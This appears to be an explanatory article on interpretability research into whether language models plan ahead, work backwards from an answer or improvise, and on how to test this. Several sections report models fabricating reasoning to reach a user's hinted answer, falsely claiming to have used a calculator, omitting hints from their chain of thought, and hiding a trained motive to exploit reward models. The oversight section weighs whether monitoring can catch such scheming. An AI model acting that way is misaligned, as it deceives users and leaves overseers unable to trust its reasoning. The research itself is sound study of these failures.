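Training encouraged planning more directly in these networks than next-token training does in a language model. Leela learned to match the results of a search through future positions, while the Sokoban network received rewards for its results in the game. Both also received the whole board as input at once. These two cases show that a network can learn to work back from a goal over many steps, but not that language models do.

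### From 4 back to 0.8

The Anthropic researchers who traced the carrot couplet also found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards in arithmetic. A user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly. In its written reasoning, it put the cosine at 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

In the circuit that produced the 0.8, features for "4" drew on the user's answer, while features for "5" drew on the question and on the phrase "Multiplying this by 5", which the model had already written. Together, these features activated others for dividing by 5 and for the result of 4 ÷ 5, which promoted the digit 8. When the researchers suppressed any group in this chain, the later groups became less active. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's answer away from 0.8.

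They also changed the answer that the user suggested, and the model consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the new one. This test matters because 0.8 is close to the true value, about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so someone who checked only that number might have taken it for a rough but honest estimate.

The model did not treat every hint this way. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, the circuit showed it finding the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. When the user gave no hint on the cosine problem, the model said it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The circuit showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. A model that invents its reasoning has therefore not necessarily worked back from an answer.

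In the case with the hint, the expected result shaped an earlier number, so the planning was explicit. The model took its goal from the prompt and didn't need to choose or store one, much as the first line sets a constraint in the open-model experiments on rhyme. The goal was also only one multiplication away. The researchers chose this artificial problem with a clear guess about what they would find, and the circuit doesn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer.

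### An answer held before the reasoning

Longer chains of thought raise a similar question. Suppose someone asks a model whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. There are three ways in which its answer could be related to its reasoning:

- **The answer is merely stored.** The model represents "implausible" as soon as it reads the question, but would write the same facts about Messi without that representation.
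- **The answer shapes the steps.** The model picks or invents facts that support the answer it already has.
- **The steps produce the answer.** The model settles on "implausible" only after writing that Messi plays football and that free throws belong to basketball.

One chain of thought can combine these. A model might begin with a weak guess, look for facts to support it and change its answer when the facts don't.

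Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They trained probes on the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began, to predict the answer that the model would eventually give. They measured success by AUC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

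| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probes predicted the answer best on tasks where reasoning did little to improve accuracy. They did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, and in the other four models their AUC on this task was only 0.69 to 0.78. This suggests that on harder questions the models compute much of the answer during the reasoning steps.

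The researchers then replaced the written reasoning with dots. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with mistaken reasoning had a larger effect. It changed more than half of every model's answers to the questions on anachronisms, which were the ones where a probe could predict the answer almost perfectly. A model can therefore have an answer ready and still give a different one because of what it reads in the reasoning.

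### Changing the early answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether an early answer affects the reasoning by steering the models along the probe's direction as the models wrote. This changed the final answer more often than steering by the same amount in random directions. In one example, a model that had correctly described Messi as a footballer wrote, when steered, that he was a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

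False facts that lead to the new answer suggest that the answer shaped the steps. When true facts come before an answer that doesn't follow from them, the steps can't have produced it, so the steering must have changed it in some other way. Steering also often produced incoherent reasoning, with false facts and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, particularly at high steering strengths.

However, the false facts could have another cause. Cox and colleagues found that their directions seem to represent general concepts, such as "impossible", more than the answer itself. If steering makes the whole sentence seem more plausible, the model might mistake Messi for a basketball player and then reason forwards from that mistake. The researchers also applied the steering at every position after the prompt, including the final answer, where it may have changed the answer directly. The experiment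 therefore does not show that a decision made before the reasoning caused the change.

These models had learned to follow instructions but had no special training in long reasoning. In the one reasoning model the researchers tried, probes had some success predicting the answer, but steering rarely changed it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) had more success predicting and steering whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool. Linear probes could predict the decision before the visible reasoning began, and steering with directions taken from that point affected both the decision and the reasoning that led up to it.

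This is evidence that something present before the reasoning can influence its steps. But if steering made a request seem to need outside information, the model could reach the new decision by reasoning forwards. To show that the model worked backwards, a researcher would have to change the decision without changing the model's understanding of the request.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared easy and hard questions in two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly test recall, a probe could find the final answer in the activations long before another model could infer it from the written reasoning. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions, with similar accuracy, and up to 30% on difficult science questions that require several steps.

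The tokens saved on easy questions did little to produce the answer, but the answer may not have shaped them either, since the model might have written much the same explanation anyway. Boppana and colleagues also found that models backtracked or reported a sudden insight almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large shifts in the expected answer. The reasoning in those responses seems to reflect real uncertainty and may have helped to resolve it.

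### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can look for the same problem without access to a model's activations by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but doesn't appear in the written reasoning, the reasoning leaves out part of what caused the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only 25 to 39% of the time.

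Models may also work back from an answer when the prompt contains no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "yes" when asked whether one film came out before another, and "yes" again when the films were swapped. It gave a different justification each time, though the two answers could not both be right. The paper suggests that the model may have leaned towards "yes" and then rationalised it.

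*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that tests with hints exaggerate how unfaithful written reasoning is. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. For example, a hint might lead a model to recheck a calculation and find a mistake. The reasoning would then explain the new answer well, even if it did not mention the hint.

The tests also can't show by themselves how the reasoning came about. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) calls reasoning "motivated" if the model would have answered differently without the hint. This definition covers both a model that invents a calculation to reach the hinted answer and one that calculates correctly but gives the hinted answer anyway. Only the first case is explicit planning, because the expected answer changes the earlier steps. In the cosine example, the researchers could distinguish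 the two cases because they traced the intermediate number as well as the final answer.

### What this means for oversight

Developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, which is much easier to check than its activations. This works less well if the model wrote the reasoning to justify a conclusion it had reached in some other way. It could also miss the scheming that concerns Hanna and Ameisen if a model planned it entirely inside its activations.

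A model can also have a hidden motive that affects what it writes. Anthropic's researchers examined a model that a separate team had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The training also penalised mentioning these flaws, and the model kept its motive secret when asked. A feature representing these flaws was active in all 100 short chats the researchers tested.

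One of the flaws was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. When a user asked for a one-line poem, the model often added such a verse. Suppressing features related to the flaws reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The text gave no sign of why the model added it. This need not be explicit planning, because a model with a standing preference for such verses can add one at the end without changing any of the words before it.

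Another case shows that it is hard to infer a motive from the text, because a habit and a goal can produce the same behaviour, as with Pochinkov's two robots walking north. Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", which one of the flawed reward models would supposedly have favoured. In the circuit, features for pleasing reward models contributed to the answer, but ordinary recipe features contributed more. Training seems to have taught the model a habit of recommending chocolate as well as a general tendency to please reward models.

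*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) therefore recommends checking a model's written reasoning against its internals, for example with activation patching, before relying on it for important decisions. Sandmann and colleagues point out, however, that Leela's look-ahead can find a winning move that the network doesn't play, so even a correctly identified plan may not predict what a network will do.

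Wu and colleagues suggest changing how models are trained instead. They hypothesise that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, because everything such a model computes at a position would serve its next prediction. The myopic model in their multiplication experiments could not make use of padding, and a model with that limitation would have fewer positions where it could reason without showing the reasoning in its output.

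But a model trained myopically could still choose its next word to suit the ending it expects, so it might write 0.8 to arrive at 4.

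## How can the two be told apart inside a model?

The most informative experiments so far changed a model's representation of a later word or move, then checked how both the ending and the steps leading up to it changed. Nainani and colleagues turned this approach into a procedure that labels individual features as planning or improvisation. The procedure tests for explicit planning and has no label for storage, so it would need additions to tell the two apart.

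### Two criteria for a planning feature

Suppose a model is about to write its next token and will write a particular target token some way further on. Nainani and colleagues apply two criteria to each sparse-autoencoder feature that is active before that point:

- **Future-token encoding:** According to the logit lens, the target is among the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most (the top ten in their examples).
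- **Precursor influence:** Subtracting a multiple of that direction, at the layer and position where the feature is active, changes the next token and at least one token between it and the target. The target also disappears from the output.

A feature counts as planning if it meets both criteria, and as improvisation if it promotes the target but has an effect only at the step just before the target. Features that promote no later token get the label "neither", even if they are necessary for grammar or layout.

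Testing every feature would take too long. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 16,384 features each, so a prompt of 100 tokens has about 43 million combinations of feature and position. The procedure narrows these down in five steps:

1. Find a set of features that explains the next token. With every other feature set to zero, this set must still recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction. It usually contains 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
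2. Keep the features that promote a token the model later writes. Group those with the same layer, position and target, which gives about 50 per group.
3. Subtract each group as a whole, at several strengths, and check for precursor influence.
4. For each group that passes, work backwards to the earliest position where removing a feature still deletes the target.
5. Move to the point where the target is itself the next token, and test the remaining features there. Label a feature as improvisation if it affects the target but did not affect the tokens before it.

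The first step saves a great deal of computation, but it discards any feature that has no effect on the next token. In the Texas sentence, it would discard an "Austin" feature that leaves "is" unchanged. The same feature might reappear in the last step, and the procedure could then label it improvisation, even though the model had prepared the city in advance.

### Sorting a list of tuples

One test problem asks for a Python function that sorts pairs of a school subject and a mark by the mark. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote `return sorted(marks` and continued with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so the "1" selects the mark, the second value in each pair.

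When the model was about to write the comma, features at the word "sorted" already promoted "1", a token that did not appear in the prompt. When Nainani and colleagues subtracted these features at a strength of 80, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and ended the function, which no longer sorted by mark. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it planned to write "1".

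The result meets both criteria, but the first change could have caused all the others. Once the model closes the bracket instead of writing a comma, the function is finished and there is no place left for a "1". Any edit that made the comma less likely would have had the same effect. A further experiment could subtract the features while supplying the original text up to `x[`. If the model still wrote "1", the features would have affected that token only through the comma.

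Another of their examples is more convincing. The task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and the model normally began with `digits.sort()`. Just before the first line of code, features in layer 17 promoted "sort". When the researchers subtracted these features, the model instead wrote coherent code that solved the wrong problem, looking for the largest single digit.

A third example is doubtful. The prompt was "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the model's formula included the factor `(n + 2)`. The researchers trace the plan for "2" back to the word "find". At that word, the model has not yet processed what it has to calculate, so the activation there cannot contain a plan for that formula. The appendix also gives the target as "1" instead of "2". A "1" was already in the prompt, and the steered output still contained a "1".

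### Planning and improvisation in 60 coding tasks

Nainani and colleagues applied the procedure to 60 tasks from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a set of short Python exercises. They chose only tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, then gave the labelled ones to the base model:

| Label | Tasks | Solved by the tuned model | Solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 | 100% | 54% |
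| Improvisation | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Neither of these labels | 36 | 100% | Not reported |

The base model failed six of the 24 labelled tasks, all in the planning group. If the failures had been spread at random, this would have happened about 1.3% of the time. But the planning tasks may have been harder, so the result does not show that the base model failed because it planned badly.

Two failures give some support to that explanation. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features for both "2" and a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct one. On the digits problem, its features promoted "max" and it never sorted the list. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan but does not create the ability to plan.

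The 36 other tasks make 13 out of 60 a poor estimate of how often the model plans. The researchers label some computations "can't say" for either of two reasons. The target may already be in the prompt, as in a task where the planned token was "for" and the code already contained a line beginning with "for". The steering may also ruin the output. Subtracting features for a minus sign at one point removed the minus sign, but it also replaced the rest of the program with line after line of quotation marks.

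### What each possibility predicts

Precursor influence combines several changes into one verdict. Recording them separately makes it possible to identify storage, and a further test shows whether the words in between really prepare for the target. The table gives the expected results when a researcher removes an early representation:

| | Can the later word be decoded early? | Does removal change the later word? | Does removal change the words between? | Do the original words make the later word likelier when the representation is gone? |
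|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Often | Yes | No | No, because the words stay the same |
| Explicit planning | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Breadcrumb, such as a topic | Often | Sometimes | Often, starting with the next word | No more than other words on the topic |
| Improvisation | No better than from the text alone | No | No | Only by chance |

The last column compares the original words with those the model writes after the removal. The regeneration test on couplets is similar, except that Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the poem instead of a representation. They estimated the chance rate from how often the model produced rhymes from the other families.

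The entry for storage in the first column is "often" because a model may store an intermediate result from which no probe can read the final word, such as the sines in Wu and colleagues' artificial task. A successful probe rules out only the last row, so decoding narrows the possibilities very little.

When a model plans explicitly, the words it writes without intervention lead towards one specific ending. Showing that an intervention changes those words is not enough to establish explicit planning, because removing the model's representation of a text's topic will probably also change the next few words, although the topic doesn't stand for any particular later word.

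The rows can overlap, as they do for "accountant", so researchers should apply the table to one representation and one later word at a time. The ratio Q, which compares a feature's effects on later predictions with its effect on the next one, can help separate storage from breadcrumbs. But features that arose through pre-caching and through circuit sharing could give identical results in a finished model, so Rofin and colleagues had to repeat the training to distinguish these origins.

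### An invented example

In this made-up example, a user asks for a sentence about a walk in bad weather that ends with the thing people hold over their heads to stay dry. The model writes "As the first drops fell, Maria stopped and opened her umbrella." A researcher finds an "umbrella" feature active at the end of the prompt and sets it to zero.

If the model had only stored the word "umbrella," then without that word it might write "As the first drops fell, Maria stopped and opened her bag." Only the ending changes. If the model had planned explicitly, it might instead write "As the first drops fell, Maria stopped and pulled up her hood," because it would no longer need "opened her" to lead up to "umbrella."

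The feature might instead represent rain in general, in which case removing it could produce a sentence about a hot afternoon, with neither an umbrella nor a hood. If the model was improvising, there would be no "umbrella" feature at the end of the prompt, and removing other features there would not affect the word. The model would work out the word only after writing "opened her".

To fill in the last column of the table, the researcher gives the model both unfinished sentences without the instruction and with the feature still at zero. Suppose the model adds "umbrella" to "stopped and opened her" 40% of the time and to "stopped and pulled up her" 1% of the time. The original words then make "umbrella" more likely even without the instruction or the feature, as explicit planning predicts.

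In practice, the first removal might not change the ending. The instruction describes an umbrella, so the model could attend to it just before writing the last word and work out the answer again. The researcher could test this by blocking attention from the last position to the instruction. If the model then could not write "umbrella" without the stored feature, that feature was a usable copy of the answer, though not the only source.

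### Features with several meanings

Some features met both of Nainani and colleagues' criteria even though, of the ten tokens each promoted most, only one was a later token and the other nine seemed unrelated to the task. Subtracting such a feature may change the output because of one of the feature's other meanings. The researchers suggest accepting only features that score well on automated tests of how clearly a feature represents one concept.

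Random features are another control. Hanna and Ameisen used them to check their results on articles, and Jacopin used them to examine where steering works. In three model-transcoder pairs, Jacopin replaced the chosen feature with ten random features and ten random directions. In 25 of the 30 tests with random features, steering with the feature raised the probability of its top token most at the last position, just before the output. The position of the effect was therefore not specific to the chosen features.

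The size of the effect was more informative. The chosen features raised their target words to 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B, while no random feature raised its own top token above 0.3%. But in Qwen3-0.6B the chosen feature reached only 0.9%, about four times the best random result, and Jacopin did not count this as evidence that the effect was specific to the feature.

The result also depends heavily on which feature is injected. In that Qwen3 model, replacing one injected feature with another changed the increase in the target's probability from 3.5 times to almost 34,000 times. The larger increase took the probability from far below one in a million to just under 1%. Reporting actual probabilities, and results for more than one feature, avoids exaggerating the effect.

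Researchers should also check that a feature is active before they suppress it. None of the suppressed features was active at the position where Jacopin's steering worked, so subtracting them removed nothing and only pushed the activation in a new direction. Setting an active feature to zero is a clearer test of whether the model was using it than subtracting a large multiple of its direction.

### Words that are already in the text

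A feature for a later word may be active only because the same word appeared earlier in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues leave such cases unlabelled, which is safe but loses many examples. A better control is to describe the target word without naming it, as in the sentence about the umbrella or the descriptions of professions that Hanna and Ameisen used.

An edit can also make the model write the injected word itself, as happened with "around" in some of Jacopin's endings. Researchers can avoid these false successes by counting only endings that differ from the injected word, in both steered and unsteered lines.

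### Edits that break the text

Large edits can give a model activations that it would never produce by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this problem with three common methods, including patching along an average difference and rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder. The edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differed from each other.

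Even combining two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, including one at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the circle.

This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. For a layer that multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v to h has no effect when Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh. An edit is harmful when it activates a part of the network that natural text would not activate. Such an edit may even produce the expected answer, which makes a wrong explanation appear correct.

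Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training penalty for edited activations that differ from natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this made the edits more natural without making them less accurate. The penalty applies to methods that learn which directions to change, so it would not directly repair a fixed steering vector.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, instead tests edits after the fact. It measures how far a patched activation a lies from the natural average μ, allowing for how natural activations vary together (their covariance, Σ):

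D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the library flags an activation if D is above 2. It labels a flagged edit harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and suspect otherwise. But in a space with 2,560 dimensions, an ordinary activation would have a D of about 50, so researchers need to compare each edit with natural activations of the same kind. The library may also label an edit suspect because its effect is large, even if it changed exactly what the researcher intended.

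Repeating an edit at a control position can help show whether its effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied how Gemma 3 produces statements of its confidence. The same edits moved the activations about equally far from normal at two neighbouring positions but had very different effects on the stated confidence, which general disruption would not explain. For a couplet, researchers could compare the line break with a neighbouring token in the same way.

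Ma and Rui used two other controls for their rhyme experiments, replacing the activation at the last word with either zeros or one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These replacements rarely, if ever, produced the new rhyme. The activation from the other poem produced it up to 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and up to 90% in Qwen3-32B, on their "fright" and "fear" prompts. Damaging the activation was therefore not enough to produce the new rhyme.

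The steered text also needs checking. Jacopin found that steering at the line break shortened Gemma 2 2B's lines from 7.4 to 6.1 words on average but did not make them noticeably more repetitive. Nonsensical output therefore does not explain why the steering failed to change the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards particular words in children's stories and had Claude judge whether the resulting text made sense. Claude agreed with a human judge on 80 of 100 examples, and in most of the others it missed a problem. It was unreliable at judging whether the earlier words had adapted to the new one, so the researchers judged that themselves. Even with Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had a context that suited the word. Counting every output that contained the word would have greatly overstated how often the model planned.

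### Effects that pass through the words

If removing a representation changes the next word, the new word may change everything after it. The later word can then disappear even if the model never used the stored representation again. This problem arises with the comma in the sorting example and in any test that lets the model continue freely.

The solution is to vary the words and the representation separately. In the umbrella example, a researcher would take the original words and those that the model wrote after the removal, and test each with and without the feature. These invented figures show how often "umbrella" might come next:

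| | Feature present | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| "…stopped and opened her" | 80% | 40% |
| "…stopped and pulled up her" | 6% | 1% |

The original words raise the probability from 1% to 40% when the feature is removed, and the feature raises it from 40% to 80% when those words are held fixed. The feature therefore affects the ending both through the words it helped choose and by remaining available until the end. If the two figures in the top row were equal, its whole effect would have passed through the words. If removing the feature had not changed the words, there would be only one row, and any difference within it would be due to storage.

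Hanna and Ameisen's experiment on couplets used this design, with steering instead of removal. If they had examined only complete lines, they would have seen that both the middle and the ending changed, and might have concluded that the model planned explicitly.

Holding the words fixed can force the model to continue a sentence that it would not have written without the feature, which can make its predictions less natural. The comparison is most reliable when both versions are sentences that the model writes fairly often.

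### Information the model would not normally read

A successful patch shows that a model can use information at a certain position, but not that it does so when nobody intervenes. In Gemma-3-27B, placing a new rhyme at the line break changes the ending, but Ma and Rui raise the possibility that the model responds to the rhyme there only because the experiment inserted it.

Removing the model's own information is a more direct test. If Gemma-3-27B reads the rhyme from the line break, preventing later positions from attending to it should make the model rhyme less often. Researchers should also block attention to another token as a control, since any change to attention might impair the model somewhat. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used attention blocking and four other kinds of intervention, so its conclusions did not depend on the side effects of one method.

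Ma and Rui suggest causal scrubbing, which replaces the activations that should not matter if an explanation is correct. If the model has moved the rhyme to the line break by layer 30, then replacing the last word's activations above that layer with those from a different poem should leave the rhyme intact. Their patching results already suggest this, since changing the last word's activations had little effect in those layers. These results make it less likely that the line break matters only when someone edits it, but the original rhyme could also have reached other positions by layer 30.

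### When nothing changes

Storage and improvisation both have "no" in the table, so identifying them depends on trusting negative results. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. In an early version of Jacopin's study, each condition had only 20 lines from one prompt, too few to detect a success rate below 40%. The later version had 180 to 720 lines per condition and could detect rates as low as 1.3% to 6.1%, depending on the model.

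An edit may also have an effect without changing the output. If removing a feature lowers the probability of "sort" from 90% to 60%, a model that always chooses the most likely token will still write "sort". Under Nainani and colleagues' criteria, the feature would not count as influencing that token, even though removing it made the token less likely. Comparing probabilities at each word would detect such effects, and therefore some of the weaker plans that the procedure now misses.
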